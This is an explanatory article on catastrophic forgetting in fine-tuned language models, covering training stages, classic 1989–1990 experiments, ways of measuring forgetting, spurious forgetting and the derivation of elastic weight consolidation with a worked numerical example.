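# Catastrophic forgetting in fine-tuned language models and elastic weight consolidation

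## Language-model training stages and the problem of forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on earlier training objectives caused by training on a later one. Researchers first described it in small neural networks at the end of the 1980s. It matters for large language models because developers train them in stages, each with its own data and aim. Training a model on human preferences can make it worse at translating French, and training it on images can weaken its skill with text. One method for limiting such losses, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most to the earlier training.

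### Parameters, loss and the gradient step

A neural network is a large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts; a language model has billions of them. Write them all together as θ. To train the network, developers choose a loss L(θ), a single number that is high when the network's outputs on the training examples are poor and low when they are good. The gradient, ∇L(θ), lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. One training step moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

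θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, usually with a new batch of examples each time.

The formula does not include examples from earlier training. Suppose a parameter helps with French translation and the current batch contains only Python code. The step moves that parameter in whichever direction lowers the loss on Python. The loss on French may rise, fall, or stay the same, but the training procedure does not compute it.

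### From pretraining to a customer's own model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in ordinary documents, and the loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that follows. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes a family of open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. The first generation trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages.

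A pretrained model has wide knowledge, but it continues text instead of answering questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. Given the same prompt, Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later training stages, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

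Instruction training accounts for much of that difference. Developers collect example responses to instructions and train the model to predict those responses token by token. The papers often call this supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It needs far less data than pretraining. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts to train OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions, then built InstructGPT from the resulting model.

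Preference training then works on whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the PPO algorithm (proximal policy optimization) adjusts θ so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to maximise, for a response y to a prompt x, is on average

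r(x, y) − β log( p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) )

Here r is the reward, p is the response's probability under the model in training, and p_ref is its probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it was after instruction training. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another and is zero when the two models agree. If a response had probability 0.02 under the reference and now has 0.08, the logarithm is about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 its reward falls by about 0.14. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) still defines preference training this way.

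Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same target with no separate reward model and no sampling of responses during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the best model under the objective above multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. They solved that relation for r and put the answer into a standard formula for the chance that a person prefers one response to another. The constant cancels, and what remains is an ordinary loss on pairs, where people preferred y_w to y_l:

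−log σ( β log( p(y_w|x) / p_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( p(y_l|x) / p_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's probability rises relative to the other's, with each measured against its probability under the reference model.

So preference training already includes a KL term that keeps the model near its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without the constraint the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Neither reason is about preserving old abilities, and the KL term protects them only narrowly. Developers compute it on the prompts used in preference training, so it doesn't penalize changes in how the model handles quite different kinds of prompts.

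Many models now go through another kind of stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, so no reward model is needed. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2 used this method instead of RLHF because every training prompt allowed such a check. Apertus 1.5 uses both kinds. After pretraining, its smaller version goes through instruction training, a second round of instruction training on long documents, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, DPO, and a final stage that trains it towards a published charter of values.

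The developer's last stage is often not the model's last. Customers fine-tune models on their own material, commonly with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. In the account of *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent variant, a layer that turned an input x into θ₀x now computes

θ₀x + BAx

where θ₀ stays fixed and training changes only the thin matrices A and B. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 correction has 65,536. The original *LoRA* (2021) reports that the method can cut the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000. Google lets customers tune its Gemini models this way, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article that also judges the technique good for small updates and inadequate for large changes of skill.

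The adapted model can still forget even though its original weights are frozen, because the correction changes the layer's output for old inputs as well as new ones. As long as the correction is stored separately, the customer can remove it to restore the original model exactly.

### Why the earlier data is usually missing

By the preference-training stage, a model normally no longer trains on web pages. One reason is that a web page has no preferred and dispreferred response, so developers who want to include web pages must add a separate term to the objective. Another is that the later stage is meant to use little compute, which would be impossible if developers went back over trillions of tokens each time they wanted to add a few thousand examples.

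The person fine-tuning a model often does not have its pretraining data. Xu and colleagues observe that even the strongest openly released models typically come as weights alone. A company that downloads such a model can alter every parameter but cannot repeat the pretraining. A customer who tunes a model through a provider's interface has neither the data nor the weights.

Developers can also lose access to their own data. The Apertus team applies opt-outs retroactively, so if a website's owner bars crawlers this year, the team also excludes that site's pages from earlier crawls. During work on Apertus 1.5, an automatic clean-up policy on the computing cluster accidentally deleted parts of the prepared corpus, and the team had to regenerate them.

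Where the old data does exist, the obvious remedy is replay, which means mixing examples from earlier training into later training. Ouyang and colleagues tried it on InstructGPT. During preference training with PPO, the model's scores fell below GPT-3's on several public tests, among them SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and French-to-English translation. They called this an alignment tax, meaning a drop in other abilities that accompanies alignment training. They then added a term to the PPO objective that rewarded the model for giving high probability to pretraining text:

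γ log p(pretraining text)

with γ setting its weight. The losses on those tests shrank greatly, and the human raters liked the model's responses about as much as before. The KL term had been there all along and had not prevented the drop. But OpenAI owned the pretraining data for GPT-3, and the remedy is only open to someone in that position.

### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

The problem is much older than language models. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, credits two papers with bringing it to general attention, one by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989 and one by Roger Ratcliff in 1990.

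McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that include a 1 (1+1 through 1+9 and 2+1 through 9+1) until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 problems that include a 2, while still testing it on the first set. Accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

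Some interference was unsurprising, because people also forget. McCloskey and Cohen therefore imitated a 1959 experiment in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The people forgot the first list gradually, but the network forgot it almost completely. The network could learn both lists when trained on them together, so it forgot because it was trained on them in sequence, not because it lacked capacity.

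Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in models trained on items in sequence and then tested on recognising them. He tested networks of several types and sizes, so the effect was not specific to one design. The models also did not steadily improve at telling studied items from new ones as learning went on, and sometimes they got worse.

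French traces catastrophic forgetting to the feature that makes these networks useful, a single set of shared weights that stores everything they have learned. Sharing weights lets a network generalise from one example to another, but it also means that a change made for one example disturbs the rest. He treats catastrophic forgetting as an extreme case of the stability–plasticity problem, the problem of keeping old abilities (stability) while being able to learn new ones (plasticity). A network with a learning rate of zero is perfectly stable but learns nothing, while the objective in ordinary fine-tuning does not reward stability. The KL strength β, the replay weight γ and the rank of a LoRA correction each adjust the balance between the two.

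The 1989 results on 17 sums may not fully carry over to a language model with billions of parameters, because pretraining may reduce forgetting. French reports early work by McRae and Hetherington in which a network was first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain. Catastrophic interference then disappeared from its later learning, because new items resembled what it already handled. Language is also regular in many ways, and pretraining uses a very large sample of it. Pretraining does not remove the problem altogether, since InstructGPT's scores dropped on some tests, but that drop was much smaller than the near-total forgetting seen in 1989.

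### Retraining in 2026

Developers now routinely retrain finished models. Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, started from the finished Apertus 1.0 models and added the ability to interpret images and sound. Before post-training, the 8-billion-parameter version trained on another 4 trillion tokens and the 70-billion-parameter version on another 2 trillion.

Xu and colleagues expected some forgetting and kept text in the training mixture throughout. In the smaller model's first stage, text made up 328 billion of 806 billion tokens. The model's scores on general text tests still fell by about two points, but recovered by the second stage. The larger model degraded noticeably less. They attribute the rise in loss on text mainly to the learning rate, which they had to raise again after the original training had lowered it, and only partly to competition between text and the new material.

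The team discarded an earlier attempt that went worse. Its launch scripts had silently left out the high-quality English web text, the mathematics and the code. The model's text abilities declined, and its test scores never recovered, even though its loss on text eventually did. The run also used double the learning rate, so it is only rough evidence of what can happen when a large part of the old data is missing. After pretraining, instruction training also made both models worse at retrieving information from long documents, an ability the team had just trained into them. This is why the sequence includes a second round of instruction training.

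All of this happens before release. Developers then freeze the weights, and a deployed chatbot that appears to remember its user is consulting stored notes. Many researchers want deployed models to learn from their work, as employees do. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in August 2025 that this continual learning might prove easier than it looks, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting*, published by the technology company Cognizant in June 2026, still described forgetting as something developers must solve before deployed models can keep improving without full retraining.

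Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* points out that developers run safety evaluations before release on the assumption that the weights will not change afterwards. If the weights keep changing, the results describe only the model as it was when tested. Forgetting makes this worse because later training may erase the behaviour that allowed the model to pass.

According to IBM, researchers generally sort the remedies into three families: replaying old data, adding new capacity to the network, and limiting how far important weights can move. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which DeepMind introduced in 2017, belongs to the last family and is appealing because it needs no old examples during the later training. The question is whether a model can be trained on a later objective, B, without the data for an earlier objective, A, and still do A.

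## How fine-tuning erases abilities and when the loss is only apparent

A training step on objective B also changes the loss on objective A. For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly the distance each parameter moves times the slope of the loss in that parameter, added up over all the parameters. A step on B moves the parameters by −η∇L_B, so

change in L_A ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

The dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and summing the products. Suppose a model has two parameters, with ∇L_A = (2, 0.1) and ∇L_B = (−1, 3). The sum is −2 + 0.3 = −1.7, so with η = 0.01, a training step on B raises the loss on A by about 0.017. The rise comes from the first parameter, which the step increases even though decreasing it would reduce the loss on A. The step moves the second parameter three times as far, but the loss on A hardly depends on it.

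Training on task B hurts performance on task A through parameters where the gradients of the two losses have opposite signs, and improves it through parameters where the signs match. If each ability had its own parameters, training on B would not affect A, but a language model's abilities share weights.

### Steep and flat directions

Once training on A has finished, the parameters sit near a minimum of L_A. The slope there is zero, so the formula above predicts no damage. The damage comes from curvature, which is how fast the loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum in a given direction. Write θ* for the parameters at the end of training on A, and δ for the total change since then. The next term of the approximation gives

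L_A(θ* + δ) − L_A(θ*) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_A with respect to the parameters. Along a direction with curvature h, a move of length d adds ½hd² to the loss. A move of 0.1 therefore adds 0.5 where h is 100, but only 0.00005 where h is 0.01. The parameters can move far along flat directions while the model still does A well, but a short move in a steep direction ruins its performance on A.

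The harm also grows with the square of the distance. The first step on B does little harm, but second and third equal steps in the same direction do three and five times as much harm as the first.

Real models are rarely at an exact minimum of the loss for each ability. Pretraining lowers the average loss over all its text, and at the minimum of that average, the gradients for French and Python can both be large but cancel out. Training on Python alone removes the French gradient that offset the Python one, so the first formula applies from the first step. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, plotted a small model's losses on an old and a new task as it began training on the new one, and found that the two gradients pointed in opposite directions.

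There is also some evidence that curvature affects forgetting. Li, Ding and colleagues, in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, linked the amount of forgetting to how flat the loss is around the model's parameters, and reduced forgetting with a training method that seeks out flat regions. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found no noticeable difference in how far the parameters moved between fine-tuning runs with severe forgetting and runs without it. This would be expected if direction matters more than distance, although they did not measure curvature.

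Both formulas hold only for small changes. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested the limits of this kind of approximation. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA. For each fact they wanted to protect, they tracked the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. They made small changes to the parameters, recorded how each gap changed, and built a linear model from the results. Its predictions for new small changes correlated with the actual effects at between 0.974 and 0.998.

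But Su and Zhang also used the linear model to make five preregistered predictions of actual forgetting, and all five failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than any they had checked. A local approximation can predict the direction in which a small change pushes an old ability without predicting where a full training run will leave it. EWC also relies on a local approximation, a quadratic one around θ*.

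### Three reasons for a lower score

Most reports of forgetting rely on test scores, which can fall for different reasons. Suppose a model scores lower on French translation after fine-tuning on Python. The weights may no longer hold the French vocabulary, in which case the ability is gone. The model may still be able to translate but respond with a Python function because the prompt no longer triggers that ability. Or it may translate correctly but put the sentence inside a print statement, which an automatic grader marks as wrong.

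| What has happened | How to test for it | Result to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is gone | Retrain briefly on some old examples and test on others; probe the activations | Recovery is about as slow as learning from nothing, and the probe finds little |
| The ability is present but no longer triggered | Reword the prompt or add worked examples; retrain briefly | The score returns quickly |
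| The format or style has changed | Read the outputs; grade them again with looser rules | The right answers were there already |

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations to see whether they still carry particular information. It can find information that the model no longer uses, so a successful probe does not prove that the ability works. The tests are most convincing when used together.

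### Measuring the average drop

The earliest large measurements on generative language models did not separate these cases. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models on five writing tasks in sequence: simplifying text, replying to emotional messages, asking questions, explaining, and writing headlines. After each task they tested general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Their measure is the percentage drop from the starting score, averaged over the tests and over the five stages:

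FG = average of (R₀ − R_m) / R₀ × 100%

R₀ is the score before the new training, and R_m is the score after task m. For BLOOMZ, a family of open multilingual models, FG on general knowledge rose steadily from 9.5% at 1.1 billion parameters to 18.4% at 7.1 billion. The researchers concluded that forgetting got worse with model size over that range.

The scores behind those percentages make the conclusion look weaker. The knowledge test, MMLU, offers four options per question, so random guessing earns 25%. The largest BLOOMZ model went from 33.1% to 25.6%, and the smallest from 27.2% to 23.8%. Both finished near chance, but the larger one had started higher, which is how Luo, Yang and colleagues themselves suggest explaining its bigger drop. The formula also understates the loss. It counts a fall from 33.1% to 25.6% as a 23% drop, but the model had lost more than nine-tenths of its lead over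 guessing.

In the same experiments, LLaMA-7B fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on the knowledge test, while Alpaca, which is LLaMA-7B after general instruction training, fell from 39.3% to 29.9%. The two models share their pretraining, so broad instruction training seems to have made later narrow training less harmful.

### Counting items that turn from right to wrong

An average score also hides losses that are offset by gains elsewhere. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that learning the name of one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare a model's answers to each question before and after a training stage. They define forgetting as the share of all questions whose answers change from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share whose answers change from wrong to right.

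Guessing produces some of these flips, so they subtract an estimate of it. Suppose that a model without the answer picks one of k options at random. It misses k − 1 times for every lucky hit. If a is the model's accuracy, then 1 − a of its answers are wrong, and about (1 − a)/(k − 1) are right by luck. A lucky answer turns wrong later with probability 1 − a_after, so the expected share of flips due to chance is

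(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of the questions go from right to wrong, chance accounts for 0.067 × 0.30, or 2%, which leaves 8% as forgetting. (The paper's text gives about 6% for this case, but its formula gives 8%.) The correction assumes that guesses are uniform and that guesses before and after training are independent. Neither assumption is exactly true of a language model, which may favour option A or repeat the same wrong guess.

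Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. These are some of the totals, as percentages of all questions after the correction:

| Training | Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction training | Qwen2.5 3B | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Instruction training | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Instruction training | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
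| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Reasoning training, small dataset | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning training, small dataset | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning training, large dataset | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Reasoning training, large dataset | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
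| Reasoning training, large dataset | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |
| Reasoning training, large dataset | INTELLECT-2 32B | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The item-by-item count is useful because an average can hide losses. Llama 3.1 8B's average score hardly changed during instruction training, yet the model went from right to wrong on more than a tenth of the questions. Gains were largest in mathematics, at 19.3%, and losses were largest in a category labelled culture, at 25.3%. The culture figure is weaker evidence because that category contains only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations.

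INTELLECT-2 gives a rough idea of the noise because Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training barely changed the model. They sampled answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would sometimes answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. A forgetting score of 1% or 2% may therefore be only noise. The noise is probably larger for weaker models, which spread probability over more answers.

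Most of the widely used training recipes in the study caused low to moderate forgetting, less than expected from the academic literature on sequential training. The largest losses came mostly from narrow training on code or mathematics, often because the models answered in the wrong format. When asked for the letter of the right option, some models trained on code gave a number or put the answer inside a Python program. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which showed 21.4% forgetting, followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random multilingual text.

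Harmon and colleagues found that forgetting in the Qwen2.5-Coder models looked large with the chat-style prompt meant for instruction-trained models, but much smaller when the prompt included a few worked examples. The weights were the same both times, so most of the apparent loss came from the prompt. The item-by-item measure counts wrong answers better than an average does, but it can't distinguish a fact the model has lost from one it has only failed to produce.

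### Abilities that the prompt no longer triggers

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) had already proposed an explanation for such failures. A prompt seldom specifies its task exactly, so the model's response depends on an implicit inference about the task. Fine-tuning on one type of task biases this inference towards that type. The model keeps its old ability but uses it on fewer prompts, and rewording the prompt can restore it.

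Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on a model whose training data they fully controlled. They had first seen ten examples remove a chat model's refusals and ten others restore them, which would be unlikely if the refusals had really been lost. They then invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the employer's city. They pretrained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people, which was the old task. The new task was to answer questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in the model's earlier training.

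Accuracy on the old task dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of training on the new one. The full run lasted 62,500 steps.

To find out whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained saved copies from throughout the run for one pass on half of the old questions. They then tested each copy on the other half, so the retraining could not supply the missing answers. A model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of the run recovered to 96%. At most a few per cent of the facts had gone, and the rest of the collapse was a failure to produce facts the model still had. Zheng and colleagues call this apparent loss spurious forgetting.

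They traced part of the cause to the weights. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier fine-tuning on the old questions, which suggests that those steps were undoing it. Later steps moved in quite different directions, especially in the bottom layers, which are nearest the input, so the team froze those layers and trained only the rest.

| Method | Old-task accuracy (%) | New-task accuracy (%) |
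|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| EWC, better of two settings | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| Replay of examples generated by the model | 18.9 | 99.9 |
| Subtracting part of the weight change | 22.6 | 99.4 |
| Subtracting more of the weight change | 30.8 | 95.8 |
| Freezing seven bottom layers, stopping early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 20% of the real old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |

Freezing raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%. The other methods that used no old data reached at most 22%, counting only runs that scored above 99% on the new task. Replaying real examples worked far better than any of these methods. With freezing, the model still answered more than half of the old questions incorrectly, even though nearly all of the facts were recoverable.

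Freezing layers can also hurt performance when the new task requires a lot of learning. On a sequence of eight varied tasks, freezing three layers of Llama 3 8B raised the average score from 47.4 to 53.2. But when Zheng and colleagues taught the same model a series of changed facts, freezing three layers from the start cut the success rate from 62% to 54%. Freezing just one layer, and only after the first batch of facts, raised it to 71%.

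The invented biographies make the result easy to interpret but also extreme. The two tasks use the same kinds of question in the same format, and the facts in one are unrelated to the facts in the other. An ordinary model's knowledge and skills overlap much more.

### How suppression turns into real loss

An ability that has become inaccessible may still be lost if training continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models long enough to see both stages. They pretrained small transformers, with 12.6 million parameters, on sequences from an artificial grammar in which every symbol can expand in several equivalent ways, like synonyms. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only half of the expansions. The new data omitted the rules for the other half but did not contradict them.

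The share of missing expansions in the models' output soon fell from a half to almost zero. However, the models still treated a missing expansion in their input as equivalent to its synonyms, and used it correctly to predict what came next. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

The learning rate η affects the two stages differently. With the Adam optimiser, each step moves a parameter by roughly η, whatever the size of the gradient. If the steps keep the same sign, a parameter travels about ηt in t steps. If the signs vary at random, most of the movement cancels and the distance is about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for steady movement and 1/η² for random drift.

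Luo, Lee and colleagues tested three learning rates and found that the time before an ability was suppressed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time before its internal representations decayed was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. A learning rate ten times lower would delay suppression by a factor of ten and decay by a factor of a hundred. So the fine-tuning data cause the suppression, while the decay comes from noise that accumulates after the model has adapted.

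A model trained on English and French text behaved in much the same way. With further training on English alone, it stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representations of French began to degrade only after about step 100. Until then, a little French data restored the language immediately, but afterwards recovery was much slower. The pattern held for English and Turkish, which have less in common than English and French. In two open coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the two stages were distinct only in some cases, so it is unclear how sharp the separation is in large models.

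These experiments also show a limit of the retraining test. In the artificial grammar, a missing rule began to take longer to relearn while its representation could still be detected almost perfectly with probes, because the model first had to undo a deeper suppression. The simplest rules took longer to relearn than a new network took to learn them from scratch. Fast recovery is good evidence that an ability survived, but slow recovery is weaker evidence of loss because the ability may only be suppressed.

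### Learning rate, length of training and model size

The learning rate also has a large effect in ordinary fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions for two passes through the data and tested five other abilities, including mathematics, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 128 examples, MMLU rose by 9.3 points and the other abilities fell by an average of 33.0 points. With a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16, MMLU rose by 12.1 points and the other abilities did not fall. The second run took eight times as many steps, so the number of updates did not cause the losses in the first.

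Developers usually choose a learning rate by the score on the new task, which can worsen forgetting. On a set of chemistry questions, Joshi and colleagues found that choosing this way gained about two points on the new task but lost seven more points on older abilities. Gentler settings do not always prevent the loss. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on bar-exam questions, even the best compromise between new and old abilities lowered scores on nine older abilities by an average of 9.9 points, and the score on a mathematics benchmark fell by about 19.

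Their results also depended on how a test collects its answers. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require free-form answers, such as writing code or solving a mathematics problem, but by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. One explanation is that the model kept the knowledge but became worse at producing a valid answer. But the two groups of tests also cover different subjects, so Joshi and colleagues suggest trying multiple-choice versions of the free-form problems to settle the question.

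Longer training has a less regular effect. Much of the damage comes early, within 150 steps in the biography experiment, and Joshi and colleagues also found that severe forgetting began near the start of a run. A third pass through the chemistry data at a low learning rate made little further difference. Very long runs could cause more forgetting if the slow drift in the grammar experiments also occurs in large models. Forgetting can also accumulate over a series of new tasks, as it did in the experiments by Luo, Yang and colleagues, where scores fell gradually over the five tasks.

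Evidence is mixed on whether larger models forget less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) measures forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text, and reports that the smallest models can lose up to 80% of the progress they made in pretraining, while larger ones keep more. It finds that forgetting can be predicted from model size, the amount of fine-tuning data and the share of pretraining text in the mixture. Harmon and colleagues also found that smaller models forgot more in most kinds of training, but the trend was milder. *CapTrack* (2026), a broad evaluation of forgetting after pretraining, finds no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most abilities. The clearest exception is citing sources, a skill that smaller models lost more of.

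These results conflict less than they seem to. The loss on pretraining text averages over everything a model has learned, and a larger network has more room for both old and new material. A single test score depends on the model's starting point, how the test elicits answers, and what the new training rewards. A larger model is probably somewhat safer to fine-tune, but Joshi and colleagues still produced severe forgetting in a 14-billion-parameter model by setting the learning rate too high.

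### What protecting the weights can preserve

A penalty on weight changes can directly limit the loss of an ability, because ½δᵀHδ stays small if δ stays small in the steep directions. Luo, Lee and colleagues tried the simplest version, which moves every weight a fixed fraction of the way back to its pretrained value at each step. When the pull was strong enough, the representations of the missing grammar rules lasted the whole run. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls weights towards zero, made them disappear sooner.

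The same penalty did not prevent the suppression. The models stopped producing the missing expansions just as quickly at every penalty strength, and the expansions stayed rare. Suppression needs only a small change in the weights, and training on the new data keeps reinforcing it. In English-only training, for example, making any French word less likely slightly lowers the loss. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would probably also prevent much of the learning the developer wants.

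Format changes raise a similar difficulty because they are often the purpose of the training. A company that trains a model to answer in code has no reason to prevent that change, even if the model then fails a multiple-choice test. A better prompt or a more tolerant grader fixes the failure without weakening the new skill. The penalty can help when the format changed by accident, but it can't distinguish accidental changes from intended ones.

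EWC is more selective than a penalty that pulls all parameters equally toward their old values. If its importance values identified the parameters that link a prompt to the right ability, it could protect that link as well as the ability itself. It failed to do this in the biography experiment, where Zheng and colleagues report 13.5% accuracy on the old task with EWC and 11.2% with no protection. With a penalty ten times as strong, accuracy was 9.3% on the old task and fell to 94% on the new one. They attribute the failure to the importance values, which did not single out the bottom layers. The experiment used one artificial dataset, with two reported penalty strengths, but it makes EWC's estimate of importance as much of a concern as the strength of its penalty.

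## The elastic weight consolidation penalty and its derivation

Elastic weight consolidation charges for every change to a parameter, and charges more for the parameters that mattered most to earlier training. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed this loss for training on an objective B after an objective A:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

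The sum runs over all parameters. L_B is the ordinary loss on the new data. The anchor θ* holds the parameter values at the end of training on A, and F_i is the importance of parameter i to A. The penalty strength λ sets the weight given to retaining A relative to learning B. At λ = 0, the formula reduces to plain fine-tuning.

For a single parameter, the gradient of the penalty is λF_i(θ_i − θ*_i). The penalty therefore pulls the parameter toward its old value θ*_i like a spring of stiffness λF_i, hence the name "elastic". The parameter settles where this pull balances the slope of the new loss L_B. If that slope stays at −0.2, a parameter with λF_i = 100 moves 0.002 from its old value, and one with λF_i = 0.1 moves 2.

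"Consolidation" is a term from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow stronger and stay that way while it learns other things. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers erased those strengthened synapses and the mouse lost the skill.

### The algorithm

1. Train on A in the usual way.
2. Save a copy of the parameters, θ*.
3. Run examples from A through the trained model and estimate the importance F_i of every parameter. Keep these values fixed from now on.
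4. Train on B, adding λF_i(θ_i − θ*_i) to the gradient of each parameter at every step.

For the importance, EWC uses the diagonal of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small change in each parameter:

F_i = average of ( ∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_i )² at θ*

The average is over inputs x from A and outputs y drawn from the model's own predictions for x. Van de Ven (2025) points out in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* that the original paper did not explain how to compute this average. Published implementations compute it in different ways.

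Only the third step needs data from A, and only once. A developer can then delete the data and keep two extra numbers per parameter, the anchor and the importance. Someone who has downloaded a model without its pretraining data already has the anchor but must estimate the importance from substitute text.

The penalty has no effect on the first step of training on B, because its gradient is zero while the parameters are still at the anchor. It pulls them back only after they have moved, so EWC can limit how far they go but can't prevent the first small changes.

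### A worked example

Take a model with two parameters and these losses:

L_A = ½(10θ₁² + 0.1θ₂²)
L_B = ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)²

Training on A ends at (0, 0), where L_A is zero. The curvature of L_A is 10 in θ₁ and 0.1 in θ₂, and we use these values as the importances. Any point where θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 solves B perfectly.

The gradient of L_B is the same for both parameters, so plain gradient descent moves them equally and stops at (1, 1). This solves B but raises L_A to 5.05, almost all of which comes from θ₁.

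With EWC at λ = 1, the slopes of the combined loss are zero when

10θ₁ = 2 − θ₁ − θ₂ = 0.1θ₂

so θ₂ is 100 times θ₁, and the solution is about (0.018, 1.80). The unimportant parameter does nearly all the work. The table compares this with other settings, including a uniform penalty that gives both parameters the same importance.

| Training on B | θ₁ | θ₂ | L_A | L_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.05 | 0 |
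| Uniform penalty, strength 10 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.14 | 1.39 |
| Uniform penalty, strength 0.2 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 4.17 | 0.017 |
| EWC, λ = 0.1 | 0.020 | 1.961 | 0.19 | 0.0002 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.018 | 1.802 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With a uniform penalty, the model can retain A or learn B about as well as it does with EWC, but no single penalty strength achieves both. In this example, EWC at λ = 1 gives the same parameters as training on A and B together, because the penalty is identical to L_A.

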